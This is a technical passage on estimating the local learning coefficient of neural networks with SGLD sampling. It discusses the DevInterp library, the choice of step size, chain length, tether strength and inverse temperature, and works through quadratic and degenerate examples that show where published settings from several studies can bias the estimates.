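The research organization Timaeus maintains *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), an open-source Python library for these estimates. In version 2.0, the function `llc` runs the chains and returns the mean estimate, an estimate for each chain and the full loss trace. The argument `lr` sets the step size, and `n_beta` sets the product nβ directly. The introductory example uses `lr=0.001`, `n_beta=30` and four chains of 200 draws, with γ and the burn-in at their defaults. If β = 1/log n, an nβ of 30 corresponds to a dataset of only about 150 examples.

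Version 2.0 expects a language model and sequences of equal length, though users can supply their own loss function. The names of the settings have changed. Version 1.2, described in Timaeus' *DevInterp* (2024), replaced the `temperature` argument found in an early manual, Timaeus' *Welcome to devinterp’s documentation!* (2024), with `nbeta`. Both documents warn that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science".

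Step-size conventions differ by factors of two, so it helps to check the update rule in the code before copying a step size from a paper. The documentation page *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics (SGLD) optimization*, from a different software package, multiplies the gradient by η and adds noise of variance 2η at temperature 1, so its η is half of our ε. Lau and colleagues use the ε convention in their SGLD update but the η convention in their formula for MALA's acceptance probability, which they recommend as a check on the step size.

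Papers also write the tether in different ways. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) specifies it by the variance σ² of the Gaussian, so γ = 1/σ². *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) writes the density with γ‖w − w*‖², without the factor ½, but its update contains the same pull as ours, γ(w* − w), which corresponds to a density with (γ/2)‖w − w*‖².

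Some researchers also give each parameter its own step size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses such a preconditioned sampler, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that one version performed best in their benchmark.

### Comparison with full-data sampling

Furman and Lau tested whether minibatches make the estimate inaccurate by comparing SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset and corrects for the error from the finite step size. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty neurons and ten outputs. They drew its parameters w* at random and used the network to label random inputs without noise, so w* fits the data perfectly.

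They varied n from 100 to 100,000. Both samplers used ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used γ = 1 and batches of 32. The two estimates agreed at every dataset size, but SGLD took far less computing time, especially on the larger datasets. At n = 100,000, a full-data gradient uses 3,125 times as many examples as a batch of 32.

This is good evidence that minibatches did little harm in this network, but the setting favours them. Since w* fits every example exactly, the gradient on any batch is zero there and batch noise stays small nearby. On real data, the gradients of individual examples still differ at the minimum, which makes batch noise larger. The exact coefficient of this network is also unknown, so the test only compares two estimates with each other. If both chains were too short to explore the region around w*, the estimates could agree and both be wrong.

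## Choosing the step size and the chain length

Lau and colleagues found that the step size ε was the most important setting for accuracy. If it is too large, SGLD overestimates the coefficient or breaks down. SGLD underestimates the coefficient when ε is too small or the chain is too short, because the samples don't spread far enough from w*. We can calculate both errors when the loss is quadratic.

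### Both errors in a quadratic well

Take a single direction in which the loss rises as ½hu², where u is the displacement from w*. The data and the tether together pull the chain back with stiffness a = nβh + γ. Each step multiplies u by 1 − εa/2 before adding noise, and by the formula from the previous section the long-run variance of u is

1/(a(1 − εa/4)).

The correct variance is 1/a, so this direction's contribution to the estimate is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4). The excess is 5 percent at εa = 0.19, 33 percent at εa = 1 and 100 percent at εa = 2. Beyond εa = 2, a step overshoots the minimum on average. At εa = 4, the average step takes the chain to the same distance on the other side of the minimum, so the noise accumulates and the chain diverges.

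The other error arises because the chain starts at w*, so its variance is initially zero. After t steps the variance is a fraction 1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2t) of its final value, or about 1 − e^(−εat) when εa is small. It reaches 63 percent after about 1/(εa) steps and 95 percent after about 3/(εa).

A network has directions of very different curvature, and plain SGLD uses the same ε for all of them. If we accept an error of 5 percent at either end, a chain of t steps can sample directions with stiffness from 3/(εt) to 0.19/ε. The ratio between these limits is about t/16 for any ε, so widening the range takes a longer chain, and changing ε only shifts it. Covering a thousandfold range of stiffness takes about 16,000 steps before we start averaging.

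Batch noise can narrow the window a lot. If the scaled-up batch gradient has variance V, the long-run variance of u grows by a further factor of 1 + εV/4. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model matches the data distribution, the gradient of a single example has variance of about h along this direction. With batches of m examples, V is then roughly a·nβ/m, so the error from batch noise is nβ/m times the error from the finite step. For nβ = 72,000 and m = 500, that ratio is about 145, and εa must stay below roughly 0.0014 to keep the total error under 5 percent. Larger batches or a smaller nβ would reduce the ratio.

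### Settings for deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues tuned SGLD separately for six sizes of deep linear network, using γ = 1 and batches of 500. They generated the labels without noise, which keeps the batch-noise error small. The table gives their settings. The last column is calculated from the formulas above, with β = 1/log n and t at the middle of the last tenth of the chain, which is the part they averaged over.

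| Parameters (approx.) | Hidden layers | Layer widths | ε | Steps | n | Experiments | Curvatures h handled within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 | 0.07–44 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 | 0.07–44 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 | 0.009–26 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 | 0.02–53 |
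| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 | 0.04–130 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 | 0.04–130 |

For the largest networks, nβ is about 72,000, and a direction diverges once its curvature exceeds about 2,800. Flat directions converge slowly. One with h = 0.01 has reached only half its final variance when the averaging takes place, and one with h = 0.001 has reached 7 percent, so it contributes 0.03 to the coefficient when it should contribute almost ½. The tether hardly affects these chains, since it would need around 1/(εγ) = 50 million steps to hold back a completely flat direction. In 50,000 steps the chain drifts about 0.03 along such a direction.

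The estimates were still close to the known coefficients, so most of the directions that mattered were presumably inside the window. We can't assume this for a network whose coefficient is unknown.

Furman and Lau explain that larger models tend to need smaller steps to remain stable, and therefore more steps. In the table, ε falls by a factor of 25 from the smallest networks to the largest, but the number of steps rises only fivefold. The larger dataset compensates by raising nβ, and therefore the stiffness of every direction, by a factor of eight. Furman and Lau suggest that μ-parameterization, which scales networks so that training settings carry over between widths, might reduce the need to retune.

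### Sweeping the step size

If the true coefficient is known, we can choose the settings that reproduce it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses this approach in a study of how individual training examples affect a deep linear network. It tries step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², keeps the ranges in which the estimated coefficient matches the theoretical one, and then uses the sampler for the study's measurements on the same network and data.

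For other networks, the usual approach is to run short trials over several powers of ten and look for a plateau, a range of ε over which the estimate hardly changes. The one-parameter example from the previous section shows the pattern. It has h = 1, nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, and its true coefficient is 0.5. If each chain runs for 1,000 steps and we average the last 100, the expected estimates are:

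| ε | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.456 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.467 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.63 |
| 3×10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 4×10⁻³ | diverges |

The estimate plateaus at step sizes between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Its value there is below 0.5 because the tether also lowers the estimate, and changing the step size cannot correct that. On a plateau, the errors from step size and chain length are small, but other errors may remain.

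If a network's curvatures cover a wider range than the chain can sample at any one step size, the estimate may not plateau as ε increases. It keeps rising as flatter directions begin to contribute, until the steepest directions diverge. The remedy is to run longer chains.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD on deep linear networks and found that a significant fraction of the estimates had diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. The sampler may have counted steep directions too heavily and flat ones too lightly, so that the two errors partly cancelled. Preconditioned samplers had a wider range of good step sizes.

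A low estimate can be mistaken for a property of the model. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree d to 500 points and estimated their coefficients with 2,000 steps at ε = 10⁻³ and γ = 1. The estimates were below the expected d/2, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs lets different polynomials compute the same function, which would make the model singular. But two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they can't compute the same function on an interval.

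Very small curvatures are a more likely explanation. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature of the squared error along the coefficient of x¹⁰ is only about 10⁻⁷. With 500 points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 80, so the data contribute a stiffness of less than 10⁻⁵, compared with 1 from the tether. That coefficient therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate, however long the chain runs.

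### Loss traces and burn-in

The loss trace shows whether a chain has run for long enough. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling to measure how networks respond to changes in their data, describes a healthy trace as one that rises above the loss at w* and then fluctuates randomly around a stable mean. The researchers rejected settings if the traces had large spikes, never levelled off or were strongly autocorrelated (each value close to the ones before it), or if independent chains levelled off at different losses.

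Lau and colleagues warn that the trace must be truly flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is far too low. Suppose the true coefficient is 1,000, with half coming from directions that equilibrate almost immediately and half from directions for which 1/(εa) is ten times the length of the chain. By the last tenth of the chain, the slow directions contribute only about 45 of their 500, so the estimate is 545. During that tenth, the trace multiplied by nβ rises by less than 5, while random fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 22, so the trace would look flat. Over the whole chain, the slow directions add 48, which we might notice as a gentle slope.

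Discarding the early samples as burn-in removes much of the error from starting at w* if the chain is long enough. For a direction where the chain lasts 10/(εa) steps, averaging every sample gives 90 percent of the correct contribution, while averaging only the last tenth gives more than 99.9 percent. If the chain lasts only 1/(εa) steps, the figures are 37 and 61 percent, so a large error remains even with burn-in.

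Discarding more steps leaves fewer samples, which researchers can offset by running more chains. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports discarding 9,728 of 10,240 steps in each of 12 chains for a transformer with 15 million parameters, and 1,800 of 2,000 steps in each of 16 chains for a smaller one.

### The acceptance diagnostic

Lau and colleagues recommend checking the step size with the acceptance probability from MALA, the full-data sampler that accepts or rejects each step. Write U for nβL_n plus the tether term, as before, and q(w′|w) for the probability density of a step from w to w′. MALA accepts the step with probability

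min(1, exp(U(w) − U(w′)) · q(w|w′)/q(w′|w)).

If the steps were infinitely small, moves from w to w′ would be as common in the long run as moves back, and the acceptance probability would be 1. Finite steps upset this balance. SGLD takes every step regardless of the acceptance probability, which here only measures numerical error. Calculating it takes extra computation, and Lau and colleagues suggest doing so for about one step in twenty.

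In a quadratic well, the logarithm of the ratio inside the formula is −(εa/4)·(U(w′) − U(w)). Larger steps spread this quantity more widely around zero, which lowers the average acceptance. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. An average below this range calls for a smaller step, and one above it means that a larger step might save computing time. In their appendix, they mistakenly advise a larger step below the range and a smaller one above it, and Furman and Lau give the same advice.

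Besides using a different step-size convention, the printed formula has two errors. It omits the minus sign from the log density, giving +nβL_n, and it inverts the ratio of densities. These errors cancel in the ratio, but the wrong sign also makes the proposed steps in q go uphill on L_n.

An acceptance target is stricter when there are more directions. With exact gradients and 1,000 equally stiff directions, an average acceptance of 0.90 corresponds to εa of about 0.11 and an estimate 3 percent too high. With a million such directions, it corresponds to εa of about 0.011 and an error of 0.3 percent. Each direction adds an amount roughly proportional to (εa)³ to the variance of the log ratio, so a low average acceptance mainly indicates a problem in the steepest directions.

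A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the chain has run long enough. If the steps are tiny, nearly all of them pass the acceptance test, but the chain barely moves and the estimate stays near zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* calls such a chain frozen. We also need the loss trace to rule this out.

### Spikes and failed chains

Curvature usually varies, so a step size that is safe near w* may be too large elsewhere. If the chain enters a region where εa exceeds 4, the loss rises sharply. Sometimes the chain returns, leaving a spike in the trace. Otherwise the parameters keep growing until the computer can no longer represent them and the software returns NaN ("not a number"). On losses steeper than a quadratic, the curvature grows with distance from the minimum, which makes such instability more likely.

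Even a brief spike in the loss can greatly inflate the estimate. If 10 of 300 retained samples have 100 times the usual excess loss, the estimate is 4.3 times what it would be without the spike.

When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for attention heads in a small language model, plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but inaccurate values without a clear warning such as a NaN. If a chain diverges or drifts to lower losses, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, gradually reducing ε, and lengthening the chain so that the trace still levels off.

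In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed divergent chains and negative estimates by hand. They report that these cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. Removing them is riskier if failures are common. The chains that fail are likely to be those that reached steep regions, so the remaining chains may underestimate the coefficient.

### One setting for all checkpoints

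Tuning the sampler separately for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) makes the estimates hard to compare. Different settings let different directions contribute, so a change in the estimate could come from either the sampler or the network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the step size and γ changed, and concludes that comparisons require identical settings.

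For each set of ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues used the settings from one calibration run for every checkpoint of every training run. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a more thorough procedure, in which the researchers varied ε, nβ and γ over powers of ten at several checkpoints until they found one combination that gave healthy traces at all of them. If no combination worked, they increased the number of steps or the batch size. They then ran every checkpoint with the chosen settings and inspected the traces again. Their criteria did not involve the quantity they wanted to measure, which made it harder to favour settings that gave a pleasing result. They did not systematically test how much their results depended on the settings.

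A shared step size has to be small enough for the checkpoint with the steepest directions, so chains at other checkpoints may need many more steps than with their own settings. Sharing settings also doesn't guarantee the same error at every checkpoint. The ResNet18 chains used ε = 2×10⁻⁷ and mostly 3,000 steps, of which the last 300 counted toward the estimate. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. A quadratic direction with curvature 1 then contributes 0.46 to the estimate, close to the correct ½. If its curvature drops to 0.1 during training, it contributes only 0.12, although the correct value is still ½. A falling estimate could therefore reflect falling curvature alone. Repeating a few checkpoints with chains several times as long would help to show whether the coefficient itself fell, since flatter directions should contribute more to the estimate as the chains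 lengthen.

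## Choosing the localization strength

The tether is meant to keep the samples in the region around w* that we want to measure. In directions where the loss is flat, only the tether confines them, and at strength γ it eventually keeps them within a typical distance of 1/√γ from w* (1 for γ = 1, 0.1 for γ = 100). But it pulls just as hard per unit of distance in directions where the loss rises, which lowers the estimate.

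### How the tether lowers the estimate

Take one direction of an ordinary minimum, in which the loss rises as ½hu². The tethered density along it is proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)u²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in the loss is therefore ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

Without the tether, every direction with positive curvature would contribute ½. The tether reduces that contribution to ¼ when nβh = γ and leaves it close to ½ only when nβh is much larger than γ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that the sum is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

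With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400. A direction then counts for the following share of its ½:

| Curvature h | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100% | 99% | 88% |
| 10⁻³ | 99% | 88% | 42% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 88% | 42% | 7% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42% | 7% | 1% |

Only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters, so a γ that works well for one dataset size or temperature may work badly for another. At nβ = 30, the value in the DevInterp library's introductory example, a direction with curvature 10⁻³ would contribute only 3 percent of what it would without localization, even at γ = 1.

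The formula doesn't apply to degenerate minima, but the tether lowers those estimates too. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the exact answer for the loss w₁²w₂², which has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2. When the tether is weak, the estimate is about

½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58).

At nβ = 72,400, Cai's exact expression gives 0.43 for γ = 1, 0.39 for γ = 10 and 0.28 for γ = 100. The low-loss region extends along both axes, and a larger γ cuts off more of it. The dependence on γ is logarithmic, so lowering γ recovers the missing part very slowly.

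### Too strong and too weak

Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the loss gradient, so the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. When γ is much larger than every nβh_i, the formula gives an estimate of approximately nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. Up to a constant, this is the Gaussian flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory.

Strong localization can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose one network has 100 directions with curvature 10⁻⁴, another has 20 with curvature 10⁻², and all other directions in both are flat. The true coefficients are 50 and 10. At nβ = 72,400, the estimates are 44 and 10 for γ = 1 but 3.4 and 8.8 for γ = 100, which makes the second network appear more complex than the first.

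If the localization strength γ is too small, the chain can move to another low-loss region. If it finds a lower loss there than at w*, the estimate drops and may turn negative. The estimate can also turn negative if the starting point lies on a slope. Lau and colleagues suggest using smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ in this case, but note that smaller steps and shorter chains risk exploring too little, while a larger γ risks hiding the geometry.

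A chain can also wander into a region with the same loss but a different coefficient, which is harder to notice than a negative estimate. On the cross w₁²w₂⁴, the coefficient is 1/2 at (0, ½), but the more degenerate axis w₂ = 0, where the coefficient is 1/4, is only ½ away. If we tether the samples to (0, ½) at nβ = 72,400 and integrate over the tethered density, the estimate is 0.48 for γ = 100, 0.26 for γ = 10 and 0.24 for γ = 1. The two smaller values of γ give roughly the coefficient of the neighbouring axis.

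In a large network, there may be no γ that avoids both problems. Suppose a typical weight is 0.05. A tether with γ = 1 lets each weight in a flat direction move by about 1, or 20 times its own size. Limiting the movement to 5 percent of the weight would require γ = 160,000. Even at nβ = 72,400, a direction would then need a curvature above 2 to contribute half of its full amount. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports this problem in the language model Pythia-1B. With the usual tethers, the samples change the model's predictions, and when the tether is strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflect only the tether.

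### Published settings

Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when chains have problems. They say they base this largely on their experience with deep linear networks, where they used γ = 1 and could compare the estimates with known coefficients. They also used γ = 1 for ResNet18, without a known coefficient for comparison. Lakkapragada followed the advice in five small experiments, four with γ = 1 and one with γ = 5.

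Lau and colleagues, among others, have used values far outside this range. They set γ = 100 for their small transformer and for a network with 1.9 million parameters trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tried values from 0.01 to a million with a preconditioned sampler and got the best results at γ = 5,000. But the goal there was to predict how removing a training example would change the network's losses, and the best γ for that may not give the most accurate coefficient.

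Setting γ = 100 may have strongly affected the estimates for the small transformer. Lau and colleagues give its inverse temperature as β = 1/log 100, where 100 is the batch size. If they also used 100 for n, then nβ was about 22, and a direction needed a curvature of 4.6 to contribute half its full amount to the estimate. They note that the estimates were a small fraction of the 3.3 million parameters and varied little between training runs. Strong localization would produce both results whether or not the network is very degenerate.

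If a network's curvatures are spread over many orders of magnitude, the shrinkage formula predicts that the estimate falls steadily as γ rises, because each increase in γ suppresses the contributions of more directions. The estimate would then have no plateau from which to choose a natural value of γ.

Cai varied the tether in five small networks trained on MNIST. Its width, 1/√γ, ranged from half to four times the root-mean-square size of the network's weights, so γ was 64 times larger for the tightest tether than for the loosest. Cai's estimator uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. As the tether loosened, the average estimates rose from 65 to 180, 463 and 840 after 40 epochs of training, and from 70 to 228, 564 and 894 after 100 epochs.

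We can therefore conclude little from the size of these numbers unless we also know the tether. The pattern over training varied less with the tether. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and tether, the estimate fell between epochs 1 and 40 and then rose by epoch 100. However, these checkpoints were not at minima, and Cai finds that the slope of the loss contributed to the pattern. The later rise in the estimate therefore may not mean that the coefficient rose.

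### When the tether hardly acts

The shrinkage formula assumes that the chain has run long enough to feel the tether. In a flat direction, the variance of the samples after t steps is about

(1 − e^(−εγt))/γ.

For small εγt this is approximately εt, the variance of a random walk, which doesn't depend on γ. The tether begins to matter after about 1/(εγ) steps. In Lau and colleagues' largest deep linear networks, that is 1,000 times the length of the chains, so the samples drifted only about 0.03 per coordinate, far less than the tether's limit of about 1.

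Stopping the chain after t steps has much the same effect as strengthening the tether. A direction with weak curvature then contributes about ½·εt·nβh, which is also what the shrinkage formula gives for γ = 1/(εt). For the largest deep linear networks, this equivalent γ is about 1,000. Under the formula with γ = 1, a direction with curvature 10⁻³ would make 99 percent of its full contribution, but the chains for these networks captured only about 7 percent.

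The next table compares five experiments. The first four are by Lau and colleagues, and the last is Lakkapragada's polynomial regression. The three columns on the right follow from the formulas above.

| Experiment | γ | ε | Steps, t | Steps before the tether acts, 1/(εγ) | Final drift in a flat direction | Equivalent γ of the chain length, 1/(εt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deep linear networks | 1 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 50 million | 0.03 | 1,000 |
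| ResNet18 | 1 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 5 million | 0.02 | 1,700 |
| MNIST network | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 250 |
| Small transformer | 100 | 10⁻³ | 200 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Polynomial regression | 1 | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.5 |

The larger of γ and 1/(εt) roughly determines how far the chain can drift. In the deep linear networks and ResNet18, 1/(εt) is at least 1,000 times larger than γ, so the chain length limits the drift, and γ = 0 would have given almost the same samples. In the small transformer and, to a lesser extent, the polynomial regression, γ limits the drift. In the MNIST network, even γ = 100 reduced the drift only from 0.063 to 0.057.

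A short chain can give a more accurate estimate than a long one. On the cross, a fully equilibrated sampler tethered to (0, ½) with γ = 1 gives 0.24. But a chain of 50,000 steps at ε = 2×10⁻⁸ drifts only 0.03 along the trough, never reaches the other axis, and gives the correct value of ½. It would need about 12 million steps to drift a distance of ½. Lau and colleagues say that running a chain for too long wastes time but doesn't make the estimate less accurate, which is true only if the tether, or the loss itself, keeps the chain in the right region.

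It also means we can't interpret ε, t and γ separately. Doubling either the step size or the number of steps doubles the variance of an untethered chain. Lau and colleagues advise lowering ε and lengthening the chain to compensate, which keeps the product εt, and so the size of the region the chain explores, roughly constant.

A plateau in γ can be misleading for the same reason. In a test on w₁²w₂², Cai varied the tether's width from 0.05 to 50, with nβ set to 10,000. The estimates based on the mean loss stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 for every width from 1 upwards, and were identical to four decimals at widths of 10, 20 and 50. But by Cai's formula, the exact value rises from 0.41 at a width of 1 to 0.46 at 50. Cai warns that the plateau doesn't prove the estimate is independent of the tether. The chains were probably too short for the wider tethers to constrain them much, since a random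 walk of 100,000 steps at Cai's step size covers a distance of only about 1.

The distance the samples travel provides a simple check. If the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, a fully equilibrated chain satisfies

2λ̂ + γ·E‖w − w*‖² = d,

because the data and the tether share each direction between them. In a deep linear network with 100 million parameters, a drift of 0.03 per coordinate makes the second term at most about 100,000 when γ = 1. Unless λ̂ is close to d/2, the sum falls far short of d, which shows that the tether isn't what limits the chain. Changing γ would then tell us little about how sensitive the estimate is to the size of the region, and we should vary the chain length instead.

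### What region does a chain explore?

Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the Gaussian tether sets no hard boundary, so even convergence results for bounded parameter spaces wouldn't explain why their experiments worked. They leave open what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it explores in practice. Lau and colleagues' conjecture about the tether doesn't resolve this, because it applies to exact samples and not to chains that stop before the tether acts.

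In the random-walk calculation, the loss confines the chain in steep directions, and in flat directions the chain travels about √(εt) or 1/√γ, whichever is smaller. This calculation is incomplete because it treats the flat directions as straight lines along which nothing else changes. Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has to learn the product 1. Its minima form the curve ab = 1, and the curvature of the loss across this curve is proportional to a² + b², so it changes as the chain moves along the curve. In larger networks, the chain may also reach points with a different local learning coefficient.

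How much this matters depends on how far the chain drifts relative to the size of the weights. Lau and colleagues drew the weights of their deep linear networks from a normal distribution with variance 1, so a drift of 0.03 changed a typical weight by only 3 percent. Hitchcock and Hoogland used the same γ, dataset size and number of steps, but their weights had a variance of roughly one over the layer width. In a layer of width 1,000, a typical weight is about 0.03, so the same drift would be as large as the weight.

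Setting the tether relative to the weights, as Cai does, makes networks easier to compare. The tether also worked as intended in Cai's MNIST experiments, since the root-mean-square displacement stayed within about 1 percent of the tether's width at the checkpoints where Cai varied the width. Cai treats the width as part of the definition of the quantity being measured, and the chain length as a check on whether the measurement is reliable. These roles are separate only if the chain is long enough for the tether to take effect.

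*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* instead fixes in advance which region the estimate describes. It samples the parameters of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time, measures each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, and gives zero probability to parameters outside a region where the model's predictions are preserved. The shrinkage formula still applies inside that region, so directions with little curvature count fully only when nβ is large.

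## Choosing the inverse temperature

The product nβ controls how far the loss of the samples rises above the minimum, which is about λ/(nβ) on average. With a million examples and the standard inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400, so a coefficient of 1,000 gives a rise of only 0.014. At nβ = 30, the same coefficient would give a rise of 33. A language model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8, so at nβ = 30 either the samples are useless as language models or the estimate is far below 1,000.

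### Errors at finite n

At Watanabe's inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, the average loss matches the free energy. For estimating λ alone, any β = β₀/log n with a fixed β₀ will do. The data noise in the estimate depends on β, and the tolerance at which we measure the volume depends on nβ, so we want β to go to zero and nβ to go to infinity as n grows. Setting β = 1/log n meets both conditions, and by the same scaling argument 1/√n would too.

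The data noise appears in Watanabe's theorem as a random term in the average loss. This term makes the estimate fluctuate by an amount of order √(λβ/2), or √(λ/(2 log n)) at the standard temperature. With a million examples, that is about 6 (0.6 percent) for λ = 1,000 and 0.27 (13 percent) for λ = 2. Running more chains doesn't reduce this error, and the spread between chains doesn't include it, because all the chains use the same dataset.

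A one-parameter regression shows where the fluctuation comes from. Suppose the model predicts w²x, the labels are pure noise, and both x and the noise have variance 1. The population loss rises as ½w⁴ around w = 0, so λ = 1/4. In any finite dataset, the labels correlate slightly with x by chance. The model can fit a positive correlation, so the training loss dips on both sides of zero, but it can't fit a negative one, so the training loss rises faster than the population loss. The estimate therefore varies around 1/4 with a standard deviation of about 0.24√β, or 0.064 at a million examples.

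If the model predicted wx instead, a dip on one side of zero would come with an extra rise on the other, and the two would cancel to first order. Watanabe calls this distinction the parity of the model. Ordinary minima have odd parity, so the fluctuation mainly affects degenerate minima.

The noise also shifts the average. Imai shows that n times the average excess loss over the population minimum is λ/β − ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. This lowers the estimate by ν/log n at the standard temperature. We can estimate ν from the same samples by summing the variances of each training example's log-probability and multiplying by β/2. In Imai's regression with 42 data points and three parameters, ν was about 2.0, which would lower the estimate of a coefficient of 1.5 by 0.54. At ordinary minima, subtracting the loss at the trained parameter largely cancels this shift.

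The errors from a finite tolerance are worse at degenerate minima. The table gives nβ times the exact average loss for three familiar functions, on the square from −1 to 1 and without a tether:

| Loss | nβ = 10 | nβ = 30 | nβ = 10⁴ | nβ = 72,400 | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.5 |

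The last function has multiplicity 2. At nβ = 10⁴, the leading-order shortfall of (m − 1)/log(nβ) gives an estimate of 0.39, which is slightly too low. The exact shortfall on the square is 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96), which falls to 0.02 only when nβ is about 10²¹.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives the bias as proportional to 1/log(nβ) in general, but that rate applies only when the multiplicity is above 1. For w₁²w₂⁴ the bias shrinks like (nβ)^(−1/4), and for the bowl it is negligible from the start. According to the same paper, a larger nβ makes the estimate noisier because the chain moves less, while an nβ that is too small lets the chain cross into other basins.

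### Treating nβ as a free setting

Studies of transformers often avoid setting nβ = n/log n because the sampler works poorly at that value. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) treats β as a multiplier on dataset size, so that β = 2 means updating twice on every example. As n grows, the step size has to shrink to keep the chain stable. Eventually the injected noise becomes too weak relative to the gradient term, and the chain needs larger batches and more steps. The paper therefore sets nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size. The β of 1/log 100 that Lau and colleagues used for their small language model follows a similar rule.

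The batch-size rule helps because, in a quadratic well, the error from batch noise is roughly nβ/m times the error from the finite step. For a million examples and batches of 500, the rule lowers that ratio from 145 to 1/log 500, or 0.16. But it also makes the estimate depend on the batch size, which has nothing to do with the shape of the loss.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) justifies other temperatures by noting that Watanabe's theorem allows any β₀, but the theorem keeps β₀ fixed as n grows. If we hold nβ at 10 or 30 whatever the size of the dataset, the tolerance never shrinks, and more data will not bring the estimate closer to λ. Holding nβ fixed does reduce data noise. With a million examples, λ = 1,000 and nβ = 30, the fluctuation formula gives 0.12 instead of 6.

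The next table shows how much researchers' choices of nβ vary. One of the experiments comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which trains transformers to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The last column gives 100/(nβ).

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Average rise in loss per 100 units of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deep linear networks (Lau and colleagues) | 72,400 | 1 | 0.0014 |
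| In-context regression transformers | 30 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Small language model (Lau and colleagues), if n is taken as 100 | 22 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B, a language model (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 10 |

At these settings, an estimate of 100 for Pythia-6.9B would come from samples whose predictions are about as bad as uniform guessing. The samples can resemble the trained model only if the estimate is small.

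### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet interpret estimates at low nβ differently. They argue that the sampler isn't sensitive to weak patterns in the data, so the estimate describes a simplified version of the data distribution, which they call the effective distribution.

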